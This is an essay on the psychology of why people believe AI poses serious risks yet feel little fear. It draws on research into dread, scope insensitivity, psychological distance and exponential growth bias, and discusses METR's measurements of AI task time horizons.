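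In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Generative AI was the only hazard the workers rated high on both dread and unknown risk. Yet when they rated how risky each hazard was overall, they placed generative AI and browsing the internet among the least risky, and malware and stolen passwords much higher.

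This apparently serious failure of the theory stems partly from what the workers were rating. The questionnaire described generative AI as software that creates content such as text and images, and gave ChatGPT and DALL·E as examples. Most people would sensibly dread that less than having their identity stolen. Nobody asked the workers about a system that escapes human control. Even "high dread" on this map falls well short of terror, because all seven hazards received only moderate dread scores.

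Carbone and colleagues found that people who gave a hazard a higher dread score also tended to call it riskier, but scores for unknown risk were only weakly linked to overall riskiness, and sometimes not at all. AI differed from the other six hazards mainly in being unfamiliar, which did little to make people think it dangerous.

Others doubted the model long before anyone applied it to AI. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that researchers' consistent results prove little because they have almost always used the same misleading method. It also says the model doesn't explain most of the variation in how risky people think things are. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that for half of the risks it covered, ratings of controllability and involuntary exposure formed a separate, third scale. This matters here because most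 warnings about AI are about control.

Part of the theory still holds. Dread still correlates with perceived risk, and psychologists also use the model to predict whether people will support regulation. It does this well for AI, since nine in ten Americans told Quinnipiac's pollsters that guardrails were important. But the theory has always been about how people rate hazards on questionnaires, and people can rate a hazard as terrifying without feeling afraid. Ruth could tick "fatal", "uncontrollable" and "terrifying" for AI and then go back to her marking. Her answers would put AI high on the dread scale because of what she believes about it, even though she feels no dread.

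People do express fear of AI when the question gives them something to imagine. Dong and Conway worked on a study of how 10,000 people in 20 countries felt about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and care workers. People were more afraid of AI in a job if they thought the job needed human qualities that AI lacks. Almost anyone can picture being sentenced by a machine, but the end of the world is much harder to picture, and the larger number of victims does not make it easier.

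### Believing in danger and feeling safe

A person's automatic response to a situation can contradict what they believe. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes visitors to a glass walkway that sticks out over the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they would never have stepped onto it, but when they look down they tremble as if they were about to fall. Gendler calls this response an alief, a mixture of image, feeling and urge to act that the situation sets off by habit, whatever the person believes.

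With AI, the mismatch is reversed. Ruth believes there is danger, but everything she sees and touches triggers the habits of a safe, ordinary day. This also explains why arguments do so little to frighten her. An argument can quickly change what she believes, but habits of feeling come mostly from experience, and she has had no frightening experience of AI.

Alief describes the split better than it explains it. A simpler possibility is that people like Ruth don't really believe what they tell pollsters. Visitors to the walkway prove they believe it is safe by stepping onto the glass. To find out whether Ruth believes her one-in-ten figure, we would have to look at decisions she makes slowly and without much emotion, such as what she tells a pupil who asks whether to go into AI research. If the figure affected her advice, she would really believe it, even though her feelings didn't reflect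 it. If it never affected anything, it would be more natural to say that she had only repeated something she heard.

People who work on AI risk are a better test, because many of them have thought closely about the danger. Harris gave a public talk about a danger he could not make himself feel. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written that his gut feelings lagged behind his considered view of AI. One newcomer to the field, who had studied the arguments for about nine months, wrote online that a week or two of distraction brought back the feeling that everything would be fine. The newcomer dealt with this by remembering that there were perhaps ten years left, or five, or three. Somebody replied that putting the subject out of mind was a useful skill, since constant worry about things mostly beyond one's control does nobody any good.

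These reports show that a person can know the arguments, accept them and act on them while feeling very little, so calm alone doesn't prove that Ruth or anyone else is ignorant or insincere. We can't judge from the reports how common the experience is, because people who find their own calm puzzling are more likely to write about their reaction than people who are simply afraid. The reports are also weak evidence about causes. The newcomer may have lost the fear because nothing in daily life kept it going, or because thinking about death is unpleasant and the mind tries to avoid it.

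They also don't show that the danger is real. The newcomer treated the returning calm as a lapse and worked to correct it. A sceptic could say that the newcomer had spent time away from frightening arguments during that fortnight and regained a sense of proportion, and the newcomer's account doesn't rule that out.

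## Why do far larger stakes not feel far larger?

Ruth puts the chance of disaster at one in ten. If the disaster killed all eight billion people, that would mean an expected 800 million deaths, yet she worries more about one man and his gas cooker, partly because she can picture the cooker. But psychologists have also found that concern often grows little, or not at all, as the number of victims grows. This effect, called scope insensitivity, could leave people too calm about extinction even if they could picture it.

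### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay for covers to keep migrating ducks and geese from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by a tenth. The median offer was $25 in every group.

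Exxon paid for the research. Its tanker, the Exxon Valdez, had spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to put a price on the damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method economists call contingent valuation, and it stood to gain if the method looked unreliable. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test and was surprised by the result, and a colleague on the team wrote that Exxon had no influence on how they did the work. A panel of experts set up by the US government took the finding seriously enough to demand a similar test of any survey used for this purpose.

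The economist Richard Carson defends such surveys in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He points out that the shoppers filled in a quick questionnaire by themselves, and that it also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who thought in percentages could sensibly have offered about the same for each of these tiny amounts. A few huge offers can also hide a pattern. When Schkade and Payne put the same questions to 87 people and had them think aloud, the average offers were $84, $62 and $122. Without the two largest offers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, which do rise with the number of birds. Carson also lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups offered more for a larger benefit. He blames the exceptions mostly on small samples and poor surveys.

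The argument was still going in 2012, when the economist Jerry Hausman complained, according to the OECD, that people who answer these surveys "invent their answers on the fly". But Carson and his opponents were mainly arguing about whether people offer more money to prevent more harm, and for the threat of extinction it matters how much more they offer. In these surveys, offers do rise with the damage, but far more slowly. Even in Carson's tidied version of the bird figures, a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only about two-thirds. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, found that Norwegians would pay 1,086 kroner to prevent a small oil spill in the Arctic and 1,869 to prevent a very large one.

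Some of this insensitivity to scale is reasonable. Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations for it from earlier research, and several involve no mistake. People have limited money, and they may value the first part of something more than the rest. In one study of giant pandas, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares of habitat, but almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200.

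People can also value a larger benefit less because they doubt that it can be achieved. In a survey that Carson describes, people valued saving three-quarters of Kentucky's horse farms more than saving all of them, probably because they didn't believe that anyone could save them all. Someone who would pay little to prevent extinction may likewise doubt that the money would prevent it.

### How feeling might grow with numbers

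Paul Slovic applied the same idea to human deaths in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), an essay on why decent people ignore genocide. His answer is psychic numbing, the loss of feeling when harm is very large. (Writers on nuclear war had already used the term for a defence against a threat too great to face.) A light that gives off four times as much energy may look only twice as bright, and Slovic argues that our feelings about deaths work in a similar way. A simple version is

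feeling = Nᵃ

where N is the number of deaths and a is less than 1. If a is 0.5, a hundred times more deaths feel only ten times worse, because the square root of 100 is 10. Eight billion deaths would feel about 89,000 times as bad as one. The 0.5 comes from studies of brightness, so it is only an illustration. If we treat the shoppers' offers as a measure of feeling, their a was about 0.02, which is almost flat.

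Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man, yet could talk impersonally about nuclear war destroying whole cities. He was "unable to multiply one man's suffering" by the number who would die. Slovic compares this with two views of how we ought to value lives. On the first, every life counts equally, so a hundred million deaths are a hundred million times as bad as one. On the second, very large losses are even worse than that, because they threaten the survival of the whole community. Extinction is the extreme case of such a loss, so our feelings about it would fall furthest short of how bad it is.

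However, Nᵃ always rises with N. It can explain why extinction doesn't feel eight billion times worse than one death, but it still predicts that extinction should feel worse, and to Ruth it feels less bad. Slovic found the same problem with genocide. If feeling rose steeply with the number of deaths and then leveled off, people would have been very upset about 800,000 murders in Rwanda, but most people outside the country did nothing. He therefore suggested that compassion can collapse, so that people feel less as the number of victims grows.

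Slovic also argued that people respond more to the proportion of lives saved than to the number. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the value of human life*, asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. They also reported that people saw more benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when fewer people were at risk.

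That last finding has not held up well. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports three attempts to repeat the first of the original studies on whether it is better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or 4,500 out of 250,000. Each time, the result went in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a public record of replications, gives the overall outcome as mixed.

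Even if people think in proportions, this can't explain their calm about extinction. Students in one of Slovic's experiments gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98 per cent of 150 people than to one that would save 150 people, because 98 per cent sounds nearly perfect. Preventing extinction would save 100 per cent of people, so on this theory it should be the most appealing cause of all.

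### One child or eight

The idea that compassion collapses rests largely on donation experiments. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people who had just taken part in a study donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who was in danger of starving. Others read that food shortages were affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. Those who read about Rokia gave far more. Another group read both her story and the statistics and gave $1.43 on average, not reliably more than the $1.14 given by people who saw only the statistics. Reading about millions of other hungry people seems to have made this group less generous to Rokia.

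The psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to help pay for a treatment that would save either one sick child or eight. The treatment cost about $300,000 in total in either case, so a donation to the eight would do far more good, but people gave more to a single child. Slovic wondered whether compassion might start to fade with as few as two victims.

Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat these famous results. Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment and, according to FORRT, found no sign that people prefer an identified victim. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. A reanalysis that corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results found a correlation of almost exactly zero. When another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with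 1,835 Americans, people were no more willing to help one child than eight.

So there is not much reason to think that feeling falls as numbers rise. But the Americans in that last experiment didn't respond to the larger number. They imagined having $5 to give, and on average they offered about $3 whether one child or eight would die. The $5 limit may have hidden a difference, since many people offered all of it. Still, the result fits scope insensitivity quite well, and it is evidence only against the stronger claim that people care less about eight children than about one.

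For AI, this means that campaigners can't count on a story about one named victim to move people when statistics don't. Numbing also only partly explains why people are calm about extinction. It explains why a vast disaster feels little worse than a large one, but the lack of a clear picture probably better explains why the vast one produces so little feeling in the first place.

### Everyone, or nearly everyone

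Extinction differs from other disasters because nobody survives to recover. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In the talk *Psychology of existential risk*, Schubert (2018) explains that Parfit expected most people to find the difference between peace and the first war bigger, because they would think of all the individuals who suffer and die. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because only the death of everyone ends humanity's future.

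*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's guess with a slightly altered version of his comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. A person counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from most people dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from no catastrophe to most people dying. The 2,507 participants came from the British public, the American public and British students. They thought that we need to prevent extinction but, as Parfit had guessed, most did not find it uniquely bad.

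A person with perfect sensitivity to scope would give the usual answer to Parfit's comparison if they left out future generations, so the answer is not another case of numbing. With eight billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion, and the larger one kills another 80 million. Someone who counted every death equally but included only people alive today would say that going from peace to the smaller war is 99 times worse than going from the smaller war to the larger one.

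Schubert and colleagues then changed the question to find out why people leave out the future. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when the catastrophe did less direct harm to the people alive at the time, and when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. The researchers conclude that people usually concentrate on the immediate death and suffering. That seems right, because someone whose answer changes after a reminder probably did care about the future but hadn't thought of it. However, people may also take a reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers want.

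People also found extinction uniquely bad when it would prevent a utopia. So they do give weight to the future, and how much depends on how good they expect it to be. A person who expects the next thousand years to be as violent as the last thousand could think carefully about extinction and still not find it uniquely bad. Parfit would disagree with that person about the value of the future, but he couldn't fairly say they had failed to feel something.

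Schubert notes that many researchers who study these risks think extinction would be much worse than other catastrophes. Much of the public doesn't share this view, so arguments about trillions of future lives may not move them. But this disagreement can't explain why people are calm about AI. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of humanity would be by far the worst event in history, and people have ample reason to fear it even if they don't think losing the last 1 per cent would be especially bad.

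### Failing to feel, or valuing something else

Someone who would pay the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 may care more about the larger number but fail to feel the difference. Or they may think the extra birds aren't worth much more money. Only the first would be a mistake by their own standards.

One way to tell them apart is to show people both amounts at once. People who already value the larger number more should then say so. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. Carson likewise reports that people asked to value several amounts of the same thing nearly always offer more for the larger ones. These results suggest that people often care about numbers but need a comparison to show it.

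The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a critic of these surveys, thought that people who see several amounts offer more for the larger ones only to look consistent. Carson answers with a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous rock towers. People who merely wanted to look consistent would have offered more each time.

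A difference in values explains other results better. The falling offers for panda habitat look like an ordinary judgement that some amount of land is enough, and the utopia result shows people judging extinction by what it would destroy. When Small and colleagues taught people that they give more to identified victims than to statistical ones, people gave less to the identified victim and no more to the statistical victims. Reasoning may be able to weaken sympathy but not create it, or people may never have thought they owed statistical victims more. The failure to replicate the Rokia experiment is a reason not to rely on this one.

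Ruth's love for her father can't be why a kitchen fire worries her more than AI. Few people would call it a mistake to love him more than any number of strangers, but extinction would kill him too. Even if she cared about nobody but him, her own estimates would give her more reason to fear AI than the fire. She may, however, be assuming that he will have died of old age before any disaster comes.

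## Does AI seem to be about other people and later times?

Ruth may be calm about AI because she expects any disaster to come after her death. Researchers have long suspected that people likewise do little about climate change because they think it will harm strangers in remote places in the far future. Psychologists call this psychological distance, or how far away something feels in time, space, likelihood or the kind of people it concerns. If AI feels distant in these ways, showing people that the danger is near should make them more concerned.

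### Near things and far things

This idea comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s onwards. They proposed that people picture near things concretely and distant things abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory with the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, you think about love and well-dressed guests, but the day before, you think about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. According to the theory, people also think more abstractly about events that are far away or unlikely, or that happen to people unlike themselves.

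For Ruth, AI may be distant in all four ways. The best-known companies are in California, the disaster may be decades off, it probably won't happen, and the people she has heard of losing work to AI are programmers and illustrators. She would therefore think of "losing control of AI" as a general idea rather than picture, say, a pharmacist who can't fill her father's prescription because the computers have stopped. The theory predicts that if someone convinced her the danger was closer, she would picture it more concretely. Since people mostly fear what they can picture, she should then worry more.

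### An experiment with three dates

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested the part of this prediction that concerns time. In March 2024, the two political scientists surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly divided into four groups. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an account from Menon's university, UC Merced, describes what the groups read. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The date given for this was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group saw no date.

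Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were about losing their own. They also said whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), limits on automation and money for retraining.

Seeing an earlier date generally did not make people more worried about their jobs, change when they expected to lose them, or increase their support for any of the policies. Reading about AI at all had a small effect. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had seen a date, they found them somewhat more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but no more in favor of doing anything about it.

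Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, although construal level theory predicts the smallest effect from the most distant date. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the 2060 forecast more believable. That is plausible, since someone who heard in early 2024 that AI might replace nurses within two years could reasonably have dismissed the forecast. But this is a guess, because the study did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

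Chance could also explain it. If the groups were about equal, each had roughly 600 people, and a small effect can easily reach statistical significance in one group of that size and just miss it in two others. All three texts may have worried people slightly, which would fit the combined result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early dates don't frighten people much more than late ones do, but weak evidence that late dates frighten them more.

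A warning about AI that names an earlier date gives listeners more reason to act if they believe it. But if the credibility explanation is right, the earlier date also makes them less likely to believe it. Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months may have been harder to believe for this reason.

The experiment is also almost three years old, and AI has changed a lot since. In a Quinnipiac University Poll from March 2026, 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 per cent said slower. People might find an early date easier to believe now. But 2026 is nearly over and most nurses and teachers still have their jobs, so people who were unmoved by the earliest forecast have had little reason to reconsider.

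Support for policies is an imperfect sign of whether people have grasped a danger. A worker can be terrified of losing her job and still oppose a universal basic income because she thinks it would cost too much. *No rage against machines* (Zhang, Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes a similar result from three earlier experiments, in which making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Those experiments were about awareness in general, so the difficulty of raising support seems to go beyond the choice of date.

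Some people already expect very powerful AI soon. In the American survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, was two years away. Surveys vary widely, and respondents in some expect it to take more than twenty years. People may also take the term to mean something much milder than researchers do. But distance in time is a poor explanation for why anyone who expects such AI within two years still ranks it below the price of groceries.

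### Trouble for the theory

Menon and Zhang's result would be less surprising if construal level theory were wrong, and there is now a good deal of evidence against the theory. In one of its founding experiments, which Liberman and Trope published in 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 ordinary things, such as locking a door, either tomorrow or next year. For each one, they chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose many more abstract descriptions.

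Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,941 people, as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. On average, people chose 9.1 abstract descriptions out of 19 for tomorrow and 9.4 for next year, an effect less than a tenth the size of the original. Distance in space and in likelihood had no detectable effect. For social distance, the result was the opposite of the one predicted, with people describing the actions of someone like themselves more abstractly than those of someone very different. This was because the abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for that.

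Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support the theory, and a 2015 review that combined many of them found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. But according to Calderon and colleagues, a later reanalysis of the same data put the effect near zero after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports that when another team repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies of the theory with larger samples, 6,513 people in all, 19 failed to replicate.

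The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a reply to the 78 laboratories, criticises their study for inattentive participants, poor translations and confusing or weak ways of making things seem distant. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment that both found an effect of time. The criticism about inattention is not very strong, because the laboratories had also analysed the data without the 17 per cent of participants who failed a comprehension question, and the results hardly changed. The other criticisms are harder to dismiss. But even if the defenders are right about time, the effect is a tendency to describe locking a door in more general terms when it is a year away, and it would take several more steps to explain why people are calm about AI.

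People waiting for an electric shock grow more afraid as it approaches, so time affects fear even though the theory fails.

Research on climate change gives reasons to doubt that distance stops people from acting. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, a review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), found that most people already see climate change as happening now and close by. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer does not reliably make people do more. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, also notes little evidence that reducing distance works on its own, and warns that many supporting findings are only correlations. People may see the damage as near because they care about the climate, rather than the other way round.

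Climate change still seems distant in one respect. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports that people are more likely to expect it to harm others than to harm them. This has remained true in the United States even though communities across the country have already suffered considerable damage. So people can accept that a danger has arrived and still think of it as mainly a threat to others.

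### Other people's jobs

More Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than worry about their own. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70 per cent said AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Among employed people, 30 per cent were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, including 10 per cent who were very concerned. The 70 per cent includes people without jobs, but workers gave similar answers, with 71 per cent of white-collar workers and 73 per cent of blue-collar workers expecting fewer jobs.

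Gallup got a similar figure for personal worry six months later. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Blue Rose Research's much higher figure of 56 per cent also covered family members' jobs.

Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and expect to keep their own. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, says people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. But suppose every worker correctly believed that AI would eliminate one job in ten. All of them should tell Quinnipiac that there will be fewer jobs, and nine in ten would keep theirs. The 70 per cent agree on the direction of change, but Quinnipiac did not ask them how many jobs will go.

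If Ruth lived in Ohio, she would be among the 70 per cent. She would not expect to lose her own job, perhaps rightly, because someone has to be in the room when thirty fourteen-year-olds light Bunsen burners.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected fewer jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, while the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 per cent. The gap between the two widened from 35 to 40 percentage points, but personal concern grew faster in proportion, by over two-fifths compared with a quarter. Whether people are starting to apply the danger to themselves therefore depends on which measure one uses.

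### What a translation rate of 0.45 means

A Pew survey in December 2022 asked workers whether AI would have a major impact, a minor impact or none over the next twenty years, first on workers generally and then on them personally. *Substance or Spectacle?* (Ford, 2026), a paper for the Phoenix Center, an American policy institute, measures the gap between each worker's two answers. Of the roughly 5,100 workers in the analysis, 71 per cent expected a major impact on workers generally and 40 per cent expected one on themselves.

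Ford then calculates a "translation rate", which shows how much more likely people are to expect a major impact on themselves if they expect one on workers generally. These are the numbers behind it, after adjusting for differences such as age, income and industry:

| Workers who expected a major impact on themselves, out of every 100 | Lighter users of AI | Heavy users of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Among those who expected a major impact on workers generally | 49 | 59 |
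| Among those who did not | 9 | 9 |
| Difference | 40 | 50 |

The translation rate is the difference divided by 100, so it is 0.40 for lighter users and 0.50 for heavy users, with an average of about 0.45. It would be 1 if everyone who expected a major impact on workers generally also expected one on themselves, and nobody else did. About half of the people who expect AI to change work also expect it to change their own. This share is higher than the translation rate because it includes people who would have expected an effect on their own job anyway.

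Ford notes that a low rate does not prove bias. To show that workers underestimate their own risk, we would need to know that risk, and nobody does yet. If AI will transform half of all jobs and every worker knows which half, all of them can correctly expect a major impact on workers generally while only half expect one on themselves.

Workers seem to have been thinking about their own circumstances. Among people with the same view of AI's impact on workers generally, those aged 65 and over were about 20 percentage points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves. People in information technology were about 16 points more likely to expect one than people in hospitality. Both differences are sensible, the first because most of the older group will retire before much can happen. If workers simply assumed that bad things happen to others, their answers would not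 differ by age and industry in this way.

A major impact could also be a good one. Ford calls these answers "concern", but a programmer who expected AI to double her pay would have given the same answer as one who expected to lose her job.

Ford is more interested in the fact that heavy users have a higher rate than lighter users. Their rate would be lower if people used their knowledge of AI's faults to reassure themselves, and the same if people always thought themselves safer than others, whatever they knew. Ford concludes that using AI makes its effects on one's own work easier to see. On this view the gap will close as more people use AI.

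This conclusion is less certain than the numbers behind it. Heavy users may have jobs that AI will affect more, and Ford admits that eleven broad industry categories are too crude to rule that out. People may also use AI more because they already expect it to change their work. Thirty-five per cent of the workers counted as heavy users, meaning that they used AI several times a day or more. Pew ran its survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of them can have meant chatbots. They were probably thinking of things like voice assistants and recommendations, from which a worker learns little about whether AI can do her job.

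### It won't happen to me

Even so, a well-known bias could be at work. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein showed that people tend to rate their own chances of suffering various misfortunes as below average, which he called unrealistic optimism. According to Ford, telling people the true average does not remove the bias. Media researchers have found a related tendency, the third-person effect, in which people think harmful messages influence others more than themselves.

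Showing that such optimism is unrealistic is harder than it looks. Suppose one worker in a group of ten has a 91 per cent chance of losing her job and the other nine have a 1 per cent chance each. The average is 10 per cent, so those nine are right to say their risk is below average. The risk of losing a job to AI could easily be this uneven, with translators facing far more of it than plumbers.

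A better test would ask a representative group of workers what share of all jobs AI will eliminate in the next ten years and how likely it is to eliminate their own. Across all workers, the average chance of losing one's job has to match the share of jobs that disappear. If people said on average that 30 per cent of jobs would go, but gave their own job only a 10 per cent chance of going, the two averages could not both be right. The first might still be the mistaken one. People know their own work well and learn about everyone else's from the news, so they may judge their own risk quite accurately while overestimating job losses in the wider economy.

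Ruth can reasonably expect AI to take other people's jobs and not hers, but extinction in her lifetime would kill her along with everyone else. If she means extinction when she gives disaster a one in ten chance, her own chance of dying that way is one in ten multiplied by the chance that the disaster, if it comes, will come in her lifetime. She might well say that AI has only a one in a thousand chance of killing her. To be consistent, she would have to think that the disaster, if it comes, has just a 1 per cent chance of coming before she dies of something else. Hardly anyone who has listened to Burnham or Amodei could believe that it is both so likely and so far off.

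## Why is rapid progress in AI hard to notice?

How soon a disaster could come depends on how fast AI improves. Most Americans with a view think AI is moving too fast, and about half say it has developed faster than they expected. But on the most widely shared measure, AI is improving exponentially, like a car that doubles its speed every few minutes, and people are bad at imagining how far that kind of growth will go.

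### Thinking in straight lines

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria found that when people continue a series that grows exponentially, with each number the same multiple of the one before, their answers are far too low. Researchers call this underestimation exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, restate the 1975 result as a formula. If each number is m times the last, people continue the series as though the multiple were about mᵝ, with β usually below 0.2. For a series that doubles at every step, a β of 0.2 means that people multiply by about 1.15 instead of 2. After five steps, the true number has grown 32-fold, while their estimate has only doubled.

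Covid-19 let psychologists test this on something that mattered. In March 2020, American cases were doubling about every three days. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans that month to guess the number of cases on each of the past five days. The guesses rose in an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, people underestimated the growth by 46 per cent. They knew there were a lot of cases but missed the acceleration, so they weren't simply playing down the virus.

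Lammers and colleagues then tried to correct the mistake. In one experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people forget how the virus spreads faster each day. In another, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time. Half then estimated the number of cases over the next 15 days in three-day steps, while the others estimated only the final number. The final estimates of those who worked in steps were 173 per cent higher. In both experiments, the people who got help were also more in favour of social distancing, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the change in estimates. If the help had no effect on attitudes, chance alone would produce differences that large about 2 per cent of the time.

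How growth is described also affects how much people underestimate it. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people how many cases an outbreak would reach after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000 among those told that cases grew by 26 per cent a day, and 256,000 among those told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million. Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than four in five people expected others to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves.

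### Two years of doubling

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by timing skilled people on software tasks and then working out how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. It measures how hard the work is, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Three years later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, 180 times as long.

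*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's estimates of how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI models can manage to double: 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and 131 days since 2023. Suppose that a model can now manage 16-hour tasks, about the longest that METR's tests could measure reliably in May 2026, and that the limit was 8 hours 131 days ago. Someone who assumes linear growth will expect another 8 hours every 131 days.

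| Time from now | Straight-line guess | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 131 days | 24 hours | 32 hours |
| One year | 38 hours | 110 hours |
| Two years | 61 hours | 761 hours |

At the first check, the straight line and the doubling path are only 8 hours apart, and the higher figure could be mistaken for a good result. After two years, the straight line has reached about 60 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work, while the doubling path has reached about 760 hours, or 19 weeks. METR's range for the recent doubling time, 107 to 161 days, would give about 370 to 1,800 hours. Even the slower doubling time of 196 days would give about 210 hours.

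Professional AI forecasters can also underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra had assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling, so the error wasn't due to exponential growth bias. But even a small error in the doubling time soon makes a forecast very inaccurate.

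### Trends that bend

Someone who guesses low may expect the growth to slow down. Schonger and Sele point out that most exponential growth eventually reaches a limit. The United States had about 200,000 Covid cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, every American would have caught the virus by early May. A guess far below what the formula predicted would have been closer to the actual number.

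A low forecast is weak evidence of bias. The first experiment by Lammers and colleagues is better evidence because its questions were about days that had already passed, so answering them required no prediction.

AI progress could also slow down. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, argued that it probably would in 2026 or 2027, because companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and could not keep up that pace once it made up a large part of their computing budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* responds to such arguments by saying that the data show no slowdown yet, and that the early part of a curve that will level off looks just like exponential growth, so nobody can use it to predict where the curve will level off. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time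 Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the abilities METR tests were still improving exponentially in November 2026.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that METR tests AI on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. Naam compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the two companies. The forecast for 1 September was that AI would complete tasks 26.7 hours long four times out of five. That length was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 26.7 hours was reconstructed from other test scores, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But people in an office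 that can rely on AI for only 12 minutes of work at a time will not feel that anything dramatic is happening.

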